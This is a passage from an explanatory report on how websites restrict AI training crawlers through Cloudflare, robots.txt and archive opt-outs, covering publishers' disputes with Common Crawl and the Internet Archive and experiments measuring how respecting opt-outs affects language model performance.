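A site can also have its network provider turn crawlers away. Cloudflare, one such provider, handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, according to Lee and Becker in *Your site, your rules*. It receives requests to these sites and either passes them on or answers from a stored copy. If a request comes from a crawler that the site owner has blocked, Cloudflare returns an error message instead of the page. A crawler's operator can choose to ignore robots.txt, but would have to disguise the crawler to get past this kind of block.

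Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and under 1% block search. If Cloudflare serves a fifth of all domains, the sites blocking AI training through this one provider make up about 3.4% of the web, nearly as much as the opt-out rate in the Czech Republic. This estimate is rough, and many of these sites will also opt out in robots.txt, but a researcher who reads only robots.txt will miss the rest. Seven of the startup sites denied Mehri and colleagues access to their robots.txt file, possibly because of a firewall. The researchers counted these sites as open because the robots.txt standard treats denied access as the absence of rules.

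Cloudflare began offering all customers a one-click block on AI crawlers before it could distinguish them by purpose. In July 2026 it divided AI traffic into search, training and agents, meaning programs that visit a page on a person's behalf. Site owners could set a rule for each category, but some crawlers, such as Googlebot, gather pages for both search and training. Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September Cloudflare would apply to such crawlers the strictest rule the site owner had set for any of their purposes. A customer who blocked training would then also block Googlebot and risk disappearing from Google's results.

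Cloudflare dropped this plan before it took effect. Lee explains in *Say it once* that a site owner can now "disallow" training, which adds a refusal to robots.txt but still lets in crawlers used for both search and training if their operators meet four conditions. They must respect the refusal, let sites opt out of AI summaries, show owners which pages were available for training, and show publicly that a refusal does not harm a site's search results. Cloudflare still blocks these crawlers if their operators don't comply.

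Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the arrangement as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reports that Google and Apple already honoured such refusals in September, while Microsoft's Bing did not yet support them in robots.txt. Cloudflare can verify that Googlebot has fetched a page but not what Google does with the copy, so for the largest search companies the enforced block has become a request again, though with more reporting.

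The new defaults are also milder than those Cloudflare first announced. It had planned to block training crawlers and agents on all pages with ads on every new domain. Under the revised policy, only customers who say they earn money from ads start with training disallowed, and other new domains start with no blocks. Because few people change defaults, this decision may affect more sites than any of the finer controls.

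### Do crawlers obey robots.txt?

Many crawlers obey robots.txt, but not reliably enough for a publisher to depend on it. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) put robots.txt files of varying strictness on their own servers and observed how self-identified bots behaved. According to Mehri and colleagues' summary of the results, compliance differed between types of bot and fell as the rules became stricter. This is discouraging for publishers who want to keep AI companies out altogether, because they need the strict rules.

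Nobody has a good estimate of how often crawlers overall ignore sites' restrictions. Researchers can count violations by crawlers that identify themselves, but a crawler posing as an ordinary browser looks like a reader in the server's records. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers this way, using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that disallowed its declared crawler. Cloudflare sells protection against such crawlers, so it had an interest in publicising the case. Chowdhury treats the accusation as disputed rather than established.

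Crawlers can follow a site's preferences only if the site states them clearly. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has a working group on AI preferences that is drafting a common vocabulary for stating them. A site could use it to permit search but refuse AI training, either in robots.txt or in the headers that a server sends with each page. The drafts would extend the robots.txt standard, but the group's charter excludes enforcing the preferences and verifying crawlers' identities.

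A separate IETF group is working on a way for sites to verify a crawler's identity. Under its proposal, Web Bot Auth, a crawler signs its requests with a cryptographic key, and the site checks the signature against a key that the crawler's operator has published. A program falsely calling itself GPTBot would fail the check. The group adopted the proposal as a formal draft on 1 September 2026. Web Bot Auth would help sites admit crawlers they trust, but a crawler could stay anonymous by not signing its requests.

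Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic now back a single robots.txt entry that opts a site out of AI training at all four companies (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Sites will no longer have to name each company's crawlers separately. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* attributes the plan to OpenAI. The entry governs how the companies use content, rather than whether their crawlers may fetch it. At Google, it will also stop Gemini models from drawing on the site's pages to support their answers. Microsoft will stop accepting its older opt-out, the NoArchive and NoCache page tags, on 1 March 2027, and sites that rely on it will lose their protection unless they switch.

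If the shared entry catches on, opting out will become easier, and the share of sites that do so may well rise. A newcomer can follow the same entry, but one that ignores it will have access to text that the four companies have agreed not to train on, at least until a network provider blocks its crawler.

### What blocking does to publishers

Publishers may hesitate to block AI crawlers if doing so loses them readers. Zhao and Berman tested whether it does, using their sample of 30 news sites, which includes CNN, *The New York Times* and the BBC. Between 2023 and May 2024, 24 of the 30 blocked at least one AI crawler, starting at different times. The analysis ends in May 2024 because Google then began to show AI-written summaries above its search results, which reduced traffic to publishers whether or not they blocked crawlers.

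A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, since news traffic was already falling. Zhao and Berman therefore compared each blocker's change in visits with the change over the same weeks at publishers that had not yet blocked or never did. For publishers that first blocked in week g, the estimated effect in a later week t is

effect(g, t) = average of (Y_t − Y_{g−1}) among these publishers − average of (Y_t − Y_{g−1}) among publishers that have not blocked by week t

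where Y is the logarithm of weekly visits. Suppose a newspaper's visits fall from 100,000 to 90,000 after it blocks, while visits to comparable non-blockers fall from 100,000 to 97,000. The newspaper has then kept 90/97, or about 93%, of the visits it would otherwise have had, so the estimated effect of blocking is a loss of 7%. This is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the block. Their trends were similar in the twelve weeks beforehand, which is reassuring.

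Zhao and Berman repeated the comparison with three sources of traffic data. Converted from logarithms to percentages, their estimates for the first six weeks are:

| Traffic data | Change in visits | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb, estimated visits worldwide | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush, estimated visits worldwide | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore, desktop browsing by a panel of US households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

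Comscore's data matter most here because they record only people. Estimates of total traffic may include some bots, so they can fall when a site blocks bots even if it loses no readers. The Comscore estimate is about as large as the others, but its interval includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no loss of human readers. An alternative method, which builds a weighted comparison group for the blockers, gives a smaller fall in Comscore visits of about 2%.

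Zhao and Berman ruled out some other explanations. They assigned random blocking dates to the publishers 50 times, and none of these fictitious blocks produced as large a fall as the real ones. Nineteen of the 24 blockers had changed nothing else in robots.txt around that time, and the other five had made only minor changes that did not affect search engines. After about 20 weeks, however, the estimated loss was no longer statistically significant. They also did not find a loss among smaller publishers, those ranked from 101st to 500th by traffic.

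It is also hard to see how blocking could reduce a publisher's visits by 7% so quickly. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention a blocked publisher less often, so fewer people think to visit its site. But a block does not change what a model has already learned, and chatbots sent publishers few readers before May 2024 anyway. The study gives reason to doubt that blocking brings readers back, but it is weak evidence that blocking drives them away. The effect may differ now that many more people get their news through AI search.

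Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024. Zhao and Berman suggest that others may accept a temporary loss of traffic to strengthen their bargaining position in licence negotiations.

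## Why are publishers trying to limit Common Crawl and the Internet Archive?

A newspaper gains little by blocking GPTBot, or by selling OpenAI a licence, if developers can download the same articles free from an archive. Publishers have therefore begun pressuring the two big nonprofit web archives, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Their complaint against Common Crawl is well founded, at least in that AI developers did take news articles from it. There is far less evidence that developers took articles from the Internet Archive, and blocking it mostly hurts people who aren't training models.

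### The Atlantic's investigation of Common Crawl

In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl had "opened a back door" for AI companies to train on paywalled articles. Reisner also wrote that the foundation "appears to be lying to publishers" about this and was hiding what its archives contained, as quoted in Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*.

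The back door exists because many newspapers' servers send the full article to every visitor, along with a script that hides the text from anyone who hasn't subscribed. A browser runs the script, but CCBot only saves what the server sends, so it gets the whole article. Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, replied that CCBot does not go "behind paywalls", log in to sites or use any method designed to evade restrictions (Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*). The two accounts can both be true, because CCBot can collect the full text without bypassing any restriction, and Common Crawl still gives away articles that readers have to pay for. A publisher can prevent this by checking for a subscription before its server sends the text.

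Reisner also found that Common Crawl still had articles it had been asked to remove by *The New York Times* and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers in Denmark. Common Crawl had agreed to the first request and confirmed the second. For some *Times* articles, its public search tool showed "no captures" although the archive files still contained them.

Skrenta denied the accusation of lying but did not dispute that the old files were unchanged. Skrenta described removal as leaving a publisher's pages out of later crawls and blocking access to the old ones through the public search tools and indexes. A "no captures" result reflects how Common Crawl builds the index, "not what is stored internally". A publisher who had asked for removal and then saw "no captures" would naturally have concluded that the articles were gone.

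Developers don't need the index to train on an article. The index gives the file and position of each page, which helps someone looking for a particular article. A developer building a training dataset reads the files from beginning to end, as the FineWeb team did, and will come across the article whether or not the index lists it. Hiding the index entry therefore makes the article harder for the publisher to find but does little to stop a developer from training on it.

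### Why deletion is slow and incomplete

Common Crawl's WARC files are about a gigabyte each and hold roughly 20,000 pages, one after another. If Common Crawl cuts out one article, every later page in the file moves, and the index entries for those pages become wrong. It could overwrite the article with filler of the same length, but it would still have to produce new versions of that file and the matching plain-text file. A newspaper that CCBot has visited for a decade may have articles in a hundred releases. Researchers also need releases to stay the same so that they can repeat earlier studies on the same data.

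Skrenta says that Common Crawl "cannot 'edit'" published files without breaking their integrity. But nothing prevents a foundation from replacing its own files, so the obstacle is the effort required. *Publishers vs Common Crawl* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that Common Crawl removed more than two million Dutch news articles in November 2025 at the request of BREIN, an anti-piracy group. It also reports that more than six months after a request to remove Danish material, only about half of it was gone. If these figures refer to the files and not just to the index, large-scale deletion is possible but slow.

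Even a complete deletion would not remove the copies that other people already hold, and Common Crawl cannot recall them. In a post about overloaded servers in November 2023, Common Crawl described traffic of 200 to 500 gigabits per second, or 25 to 60 one-gigabyte files every second. At that rate, users together downloaded the equivalent of a complete release of today's size about every 25 to 60 minutes, though many of them were probably downloading the same files.

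### The publishers' letters

Common Crawl's registry of opt-out requests now includes leading news organisations such as the BBC, the *Financial Times*, Reuters, the Associated Press and *Le Monde*, according to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026). A single entry from the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, covers more than 900 news sites.

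The Alliance thinks the registry achieves little. According to Playwire, an advertising company that works for publishers, the Alliance objects that Common Crawl links to the registry from the bottom of its homepage, does not tell developers to leave out the sites on it, does not forbid AI training and has no means of enforcement. Developers could use the registry to filter old releases, but they are not obliged to.

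On 29 April 2026 the Alliance wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, urging it to honour their requests to remove content from dozens of sites (Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026)).

Digital Content Next (DCN), a trade body for large American digital publishers, went further in June with a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop collecting, keeping or sharing DCN members' protected content and remove it from existing datasets. Tobitt reports that DCN's lawyers wrote, "Copyright law is not an opt-out regime", and argued that Common Crawl should have asked for permission before copying anything. If a court accepted that argument, it would undermine the whole registry. The lawyers also accused Common Crawl of promoting its datasets to companies that it knew were building competing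 products.

DCN's lawyers are also considering a claim, separate from copyright, that Common Crawl made fraudulent or negligent misrepresentations. They say that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying with a removal request, then said after long delays that the technical work would cost too much. Skrenta, who declined to comment on the letter, had said in November that nobody at Common Crawl ever claimed removal was "instantaneous or complete". This claim therefore depends a good deal on what Common Crawl wrote to each publisher.

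AI companies' donations to Common Crawl have added to the suspicion. Skrenta says that the donations are "a small fraction" of what the foundation needs and that no donor controls what it collects or removes. Digital Applied claims that AI companies provide more than 60% of the budget, which contradicts Common Crawl's account. The known gifts from OpenAI and Anthropic are far too small to make up that share, so the claim is doubtful unless other AI companies gave much more.

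No publisher appears to have sued Common Crawl. In autumn 2026, however, *The New York Times* and a group of regional newspapers sued Brave Software, which makes a web browser and runs a search engine. They allege that Brave is a "dealer" that sells scraped news to leading AI companies as training data (Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*). Common Crawl charges nothing for its data, which may matter to a court, but the suit shows that publishers are willing to sue the suppliers of text as well as the developers who train on it.

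### How many news sites block the Internet Archive?

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is a less obvious target, since it shows readers one old page at a time. But in January 2026 Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported that several large publishers were restricting it. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes the main findings. *The Guardian* removed its articles from the Archive's APIs, which programs use to request data, and from the Wayback Machine's lists of addresses, but left its homepages and topic pages. *The New York Times* blocked the Archive's crawlers outright. A *Times* spokesperson said the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access to Times content", including to AI companies.

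Nieman Lab also checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites and found that 241 disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Archive. One company's decision explains most of that January count, much as Shoptet's template explains most of the Czech opt-outs. USA Today Co., the largest American newspaper chain, owned 87% of the 241 sites and 18% of the full list. Both figures come to about 210 sites, so practically all of the chain's sites had the block. Only about 3% of the other sites did, or 5% if the chain owned about 80% of the blocking sites, as Nieman Lab later reported.

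The practice then spread to other chains. In May, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reported blocks on 382 sites, 342 of them local. Many of these sites belonged to five of the seven largest local news publishers in the United States, including McClatchy, Advance Local and two companies owned by the hedge fund Alden Global Capital. The increase from 241 to 382 overstates how fast blocking grew, because the May count searched for more crawler names and included sites outside the original list.

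A line in robots.txt also doesn't prove that the Archive has stopped saving a site. The Archive announced in 2017 that it would no longer follow robots.txt and that site owners could ask for exclusion by email (The Intercept, 2023). Some publishers are blocking the wrong crawler name. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, told Deck and Tameez that it does not use "ia_archiverbot" or two similar names. *Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition* (Sandlin, 2026) repeats Forbes's count of 23 major news sites that block "ia_archiverbot". The counts are better evidence of what publishers want than of what the Archive has lost. Measures such as the *Times*'s block and exclusions from the Wayback Machine, which no longer shows pages from the *Des Moines Register*, are more effective.

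### Did AI companies take text through the Wayback Machine?

No news publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles through the Internet Archive. *The Guardian* said it had not documented any cases and was acting as a precaution. Robert Hahn, its head of licensing, was mainly worried that an AI company could have connected its systems to the Archive's APIs. He called the Wayback Machine "less risky" because its data is less well structured (Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*).

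Reddit is the only large site known to have claimed that AI companies scraped its data from the Wayback Machine. In August 2025 it said it had caught them doing so, and it limited the Archive to archiving Reddit's homepage, according to a report in The Verge that Willison quotes. Reddit sells its data to AI companies, so it had a commercial reason to block free access, but also probably a stronger incentive than most sites to look for scraping, and it had probably looked harder.

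In 2023 an unidentified user of Amazon's cloud sent the Internet Archive tens of thousands of requests per second and briefly knocked it offline. AlternativeTo's *Internet Archive overwhelmed by AI data harvesting company* blames an AI company, but the Archive also holds millions of scanned books, so the user may not have wanted web pages. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* mentions a 2023 *Washington Post* analysis that found the Wayback Machine among the sources of Google's C4 dataset. Google built C4 from Common Crawl, so Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, must have copied those pages from the Wayback Machine. Some archived text therefore reached language models through Common Crawl.

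Graham calls the publishers' fears "unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), and Graham's description of the system partly supports this. The files behind the Wayback Machine are generally not open to the public, and the Archive limits how fast anyone can request pages. At the request of the *Times* and some other publishers, it has also turned off the feature that lists all the saved addresses on their sites (Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director* (2026)). A developer who wanted ten million news articles would find Common Crawl far more convenient.

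Still, the lack of documented cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because publishers could hardly have noticed a program copying their articles from the Wayback Machine. Those requests appear in the Archive's records, not the newspaper's. Graham also says the Archive responds to "new scraping patterns as they emerge", which suggests people do try. Small-scale scraping has probably happened, but nothing public suggests that the Wayback Machine has been an important source of news text for any model.

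### Is blocking the archives worth the harm?

Publishers have a reason to block even without proof of past scraping. An AI company negotiating for a newspaper's articles will offer less if it can get them free elsewhere. Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, opposes the blocks but also explains them as part of a negotiation. Hahn of *The Guardian* thinks that others abuse what the Archive does, but doesn't blame the Archive itself, whose staff "tend to be good citizens" (Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026)). J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, said the blocking "absolutely sucks" but is "also rational".

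The main argument against blocking archives is that web pages disappear and publishers are bad at preserving them. According to Graham, the Pew Research Center found that 38% of a collection of ten-year-old web addresses no longer worked. The Internet Archive estimates that the Wayback Machine has saved about 15% of the pages that would otherwise have vanished. Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million archived news articles in 249 languages, according to Archive staff figures cited by the digital rights group EFF. Newspapers also close, as the *Rocky Mountain News* did in 2009 after 150 years. More than 2,100 American papers have closed since 2004. If a paper blocks the Archive and later goes bankrupt, there may be no public copy of what it published in between.

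EFF compares the blocks to a publisher forbidding libraries to keep copies of its newspaper. The comparison works for preservation, but a library bought its copy, and only people who came to the building could read it. The Wayback Machine can offer an article to the whole world, free, on the day it appears. A delay would remove much of this difference. A Techdirt reader who manages websites suggested that publishers give the Archive a private feed to store now and release later. This would preserve the record without giving AI companies recent articles, although historians would have to wait.

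Masnick also argues that blocking the Archive "isn't going to stop AI training". He is right that developers have other sources, such as their own crawlers, licences and the Common Crawl releases they already hold. But publishers may be satisfied if closing the free routes makes a licence worth buying. Limiting Common Crawl makes sense for that purpose, because developers build datasets from it. Limiting the Wayback Machine seems a poor trade, because it gives up a definite public benefit to close a route that few developers appear to have used.

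### Who loses each archive?

Large AI developers lose the least when news sites leave Common Crawl, because they run their own crawlers, can pay for licences and may have kept every earlier Common Crawl release. A small developer without a crawler loses access to all new articles from those sites, and to the earlier ones too if Common Crawl deletes old files. Neither kind of developer loses much when a newspaper blocks the Wayback Machine, because it was never a practical way to get text in bulk.

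Academics depend on both archives. Common Crawl says that more than 10,000 research papers cite it, and many are about language, translation or misinformation rather than building chatbots. Reputable news sites block crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do, so a researcher who uses recent Common Crawl releases to compare the two will have too little text from reputable sites. Researchers can rarely buy the missing text. Dave Hansen, who directs the Authors Alliance, a group for writers who want wide access to their work, recalls a library that faced a six-figure price to license one large newspaper's data.

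Journalists mainly lose the Wayback Machine. They use it to see how a story or an official statement has changed, and to find reporting by newspapers that no longer exist. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with few remaining papers, wrote that the work would be "incredibly difficult" without it. The *Times* blocks the archive, but according to Graham, a senior researcher there said that the staff use the Wayback Machine "all the time" and have found material in it that is missing from the paper's own archives. More than 200 journalists have signed a letter supporting the Wayback Machine, and over 300 local newsrooms are taking part in a project to have the Archive preserve their work.

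News publishers' blocks on the Internet Archive affect courts less. The Archive's staff provide affidavits hundreds of times a year to confirm that an archived page is genuine, often in cases about a faulty product or a company's misleading claims. The important page in such a case is usually the company's own, which a newspaper's block does not affect. Courts would lose more evidence if companies and public bodies also started blocking the Archive. In May 2026 the US Justice Department took down 4,772 press releases from the federal prosecutor's office in Washington, including hundreds about the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The Archive could document every one of them because it had been free to copy the site.

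## Do models get worse without the restricted pages?

A small model trained without the restricted pages scores about as well on standard tests as one trained with them. It probably loses some medical knowledge, and a loss of recent news or local reporting would hardly show in its scores. The evidence on large models is less direct, because their developers usually train one model on one collection of text and have nothing to compare it with.

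### The data compliance gap

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, ran the most direct experiment. They defined the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between a model trained on all the crawled text and one trained only on text whose sites have not opted out:

gap = score with all text − score with compliant text

The two models must be alike in every other way, including size and number of training tokens. A positive gap means respecting opt-outs makes the model worse.

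The researchers started from FineWeb-Edu, the educational selection from FineWeb. They checked each site's robots.txt as of January 2025 and removed pages that were off limits to any of 11 AI crawlers, or to crawlers in general. This cut the number of tokens by 8%, with the largest losses in news, science and technology, and health. They then trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of the full text and another on 100 billion tokens of the remaining text. For a third model, they also removed pages from 1,158 news publishers, whether or not the publishers had opted out, which cut about another 4% of the tokens.

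The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ten standard tests, next to the score that guessing would produce.

| Test | Guessing | All text | Compliant | Compliant, no news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
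| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 33 | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | about 0 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Published average | | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
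| Average without WinoGrande | | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

The compliant model has a slightly higher published average, and removing the news publishers barely changes the average. The ten scores in the last column average 42.75, so the published 42.6 looks like a small error. Fan and colleagues conclude that the gap in general knowledge is close to zero.

### How much does the zero prove?

The compliant model leads only because of its WinoGrande score. Without that test, the model trained on all text is ahead of it by 0.3 points. But the model without news, which had even more text removed, then ties with the model trained on all text. It is hard to see how removing more text could reverse a loss caused by removing less, so differences of this size are probably noise.

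Several of the tests are also too hard for models this small, so they can't show which model learned more. All three models are practically guessing on CommonsenseQA and score only a little above chance on OpenBookQA. On the more informative tests, the compliant model is 0.9 points behind on ARC-Easy, 0.5 points behind on PIQA and level on HellaSwag. The experiment therefore rules out a large general loss for small models, but not a loss of a point or so.

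Neither model ran short of text. The compliant collection that Fan and colleagues used for their longer runs held 4.5 trillion tokens, so training a model on 100 billion uses about 2% of it. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of a different mix of pages. A developer that needs every available token would also have 8% less text, though it could partly make up for that by repeating its best text in training.

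Because FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, even the "all text" model was trained without anything a newspaper published after blocking CCBot. A company with its own crawler or a licence may have those articles. The experiment does not measure how much of an advantage that company would have over Common Crawl's users.

Copies on other sites also reduce the loss, because a model can learn the facts of widely reported events without the original page. Fan and colleagues searched both versions for 50-word passages that also appear on the *New York Times* site. They found one in 0.354% of the documents in the full collection and 0.267% in the compliant one, so removing the newspaper's pages and those of the other opted-out sites eliminated only a quarter of the matches. Blogs had reposted whole articles. An Associated Press report on the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan was on a medical news site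 that blocks crawlers, but also on another newspaper's site.

The researchers applied the opt-outs retroactively. If a site had blocked crawlers by January 2025, they removed its pages from every year, including pages CCBot had captured long before the block. This simulates deleting stored copies as well as blocking future visits. For older text, it is a harsher test than most developers face, because anyone who kept old Common Crawl releases still has the pages. The test is milder in another respect, because it uses text collected up to 2024 and so leaves out the harm from missing news that blocked sites publish later.

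### What the compliant models lost

Fan and colleagues found clearer losses on Pinocchio, a set of factual questions sorted by type. The compliant model was noticeably worse at facts from tables, lists and databases, and at spotting claims altered to mislead a model. The researchers suspect that science and medical sites supply much of the tabular material and that newspapers help models resist false claims. But removing the 1,158 news publishers did not reduce scores on the questions about recent changes or political claims, where news ought to help most.

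Losses seem most likely in medicine. To test fields separately with less compute, the researchers took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without one group of restricted sites. Adding the medical sites raised its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on Pinocchio's questions about public health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding the restricted news or science sites instead changed these two scores by at most 1.1 points, so the medical sites made a larger difference, though not by much.

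Medicine may have stood out only because the medical group was larger, with about 10 billion tokens against 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science. Even so, 10 billion tokens is about 0.2% of the whole collection, and the researchers added the pages in their natural proportion. Gains of two points from so little text need confirmation from a repeat run. In a shorter version of the experiment, with 100 billion tokens in all, the medical pages did not improve the PubMedQA score. The researchers write that the gap became less prominent with longer training, but the gap in medicine grew.

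If the medical loss is real, developers may be able to recover part of it. One of the sites restricted by robots.txt belongs to BioMed Central, a publisher of open-access journals. Many of the same papers are also available from PubMed Central, an American public archive, under open licences that allow anyone to reuse them.

The researchers also tested knowledge of the *New York Times* with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in its articles. The model trained on all text got 28.9% right and the compliant model 27.5%. Guessing would give 25%, and the sampling error is about 1.4 points for each model, so the difference between them could easily be chance. A compliant model trained on 17 times as much text scored 30.2%, and adding news from opted-out sites at the end of its training did not help. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, got 89.8% right without being shown the articles. The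 test models scored so close to guessing that their results are a poor guide to how much worse a model like GPT-4o would do without the restricted pages.

### Apertus, a large model that respects opt-outs

The largest model built on the same principle is Apertus, from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The team took the robots.txt files, again as of January 2025, of the million largest English sources and the million largest in other languages, and applied them to pages going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. If a site's file was unavailable, the team kept its pages.

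Opt-outs evidently leave enough text for a training run as long as Apertus's. *Common Corpus* reports that the best-documented models of early 2025 were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, which puts Apertus at the lower end of the range.

The next table compares Apertus with Llama from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba, and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that publishes its training data. All scores are from before the models were trained as chatbots. INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages.

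| Model | Parameters | General language tests | MMLU | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 8 billion | 65.8 | 61.6 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 65.4 | 63.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 64.4 | 71.9 | 53.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 64.0 | 60.5 | 33.8 |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 67.5 | 65.2 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 67.3 | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 69.8 | 83.3 | 69.7 |
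| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 67.7 | 71.9 | 50.6 |

The smaller Apertus model is about as good as Meta's model of the same size, and better in languages other than English. The larger one performs about as well as its rivals on general language tasks but scores 11 points below Llama and 18 below Qwen on MMLU. Both of those models were already a year old when it came out.

Those 11 points don't isolate the effect of data compliance, because the Apertus team did not train a second model on the unfiltered text and its model differed from Meta's in many other ways. About 40% of Apertus's training text was not in English, and the team used a training method that skips some tokens so that the model cannot memorise passages. OLMo 2, with less than half as many parameters, also beat the larger Apertus on MMLU. Apertus gained under 4 points on that test when it grew from 8 to 70 billion parameters, whereas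 Llama gained more than 12, which suggests that something went wrong in training the larger Apertus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they had no time to work out how the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, should change with scale.

After its training as a chatbot, the larger Apertus scored 30.8 on a set of competition mathematics problems and Qwen2.5 scored 67.8. The team attributes the model's weakness in mathematics and coding to the lack of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, and this has little to do with web pages. Apertus shows that a public project can build a useful model while respecting opt-outs, but we don't know what the same project would have achieved with the excluded pages.

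### Models trained only on openly licensed text

Some developers have gone much further and trained only on openly licensed and public-domain text, which excludes even most of the sites that have never objected to AI training. If such models did well, further blocking would do developers little harm.

Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, on the Common Pile. The collection holds about 8 terabytes, but most of that is computer code and patents, and filtering reduced it to 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens. The team went through its better sources six times to reach a trillion tokens.

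They first ran a controlled test, training small models that differed only in their data. The model trained on Common Pile text averaged 40.8, and the one trained on FineWeb averaged 43.7. The Common Pile model did as well on school science and MMLU but much worse on HellaSwag (39.9 against 48.2) and PIQA (65.8 against 73.4), which test familiarity with everyday life. The researchers point to earlier work in which HellaSwag scores depended mostly on text about topics such as hobbies and sports, and on personal blogs and tutorials, which people rarely publish under an open licence.

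The first full-sized Comma model averaged 54.7 on 11 tests. Five models of the same size, trained on a trillion tokens of mostly unlicensed text, scored between 48.6 and 54.5, with Meta's first LLaMA at 53.4. But Comma's lead depends on the two coding tests. Without them it averages 58.9, behind LLaMA's 59.9 and ahead of only one of the five. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code under open licences, so it is unsurprising that an openly licensed model does best at coding.

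A second Comma model was trained on two trillion tokens, which meant using some sources 16 times. It averaged 57.4, slightly above Llama 2 and slightly below an early DeepSeek model, both trained on the same number of tokens. Qwen3, which is similar in size but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 71.3 on the tests used for the first Comma model. Kandpal and colleagues rightly warn against blaming the licences for that whole difference, since Qwen3 was trained on far more text. But training on 36 trillion tokens from the Common Pile would mean going through it almost 80 times. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, so the supply is at least growing.

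A team led by the French company PleIAs trained models with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters on *Common Corpus*, its multilingual collection of two trillion tokens. On a multilingual grammar test, the larger model scored 79.7%, practically the same as Google's Gemma 3 model with a billion parameters (79.9%). It did much worse than Gemma at choosing the right ending for a story (52.6% against 59.4%) and at picking causes and effects (54.1% against 59.3%). Guessing gives 50% on both, so the model had learned the grammar of its languages but not much common sense. The team considers the collection large enough only for small models.

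Developers can therefore train a model about as good as those of 2023 on openly licensed text. They would have at least that much text left if many more sites opted out, because most of the web is neither openly licensed nor blocked.

### Can synthetic text replace what is missing?

A developer that is short of text can have a model write more. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. Their collection of 211 billion tokens combines openly licensed and public-domain text, government websites that they consider low-risk, and a good deal of synthetic text, such as rewritten web pages, worked mathematics problems and model-written instructions with answers. To compare this collection with several others, they trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens from each and kept everything else the same.

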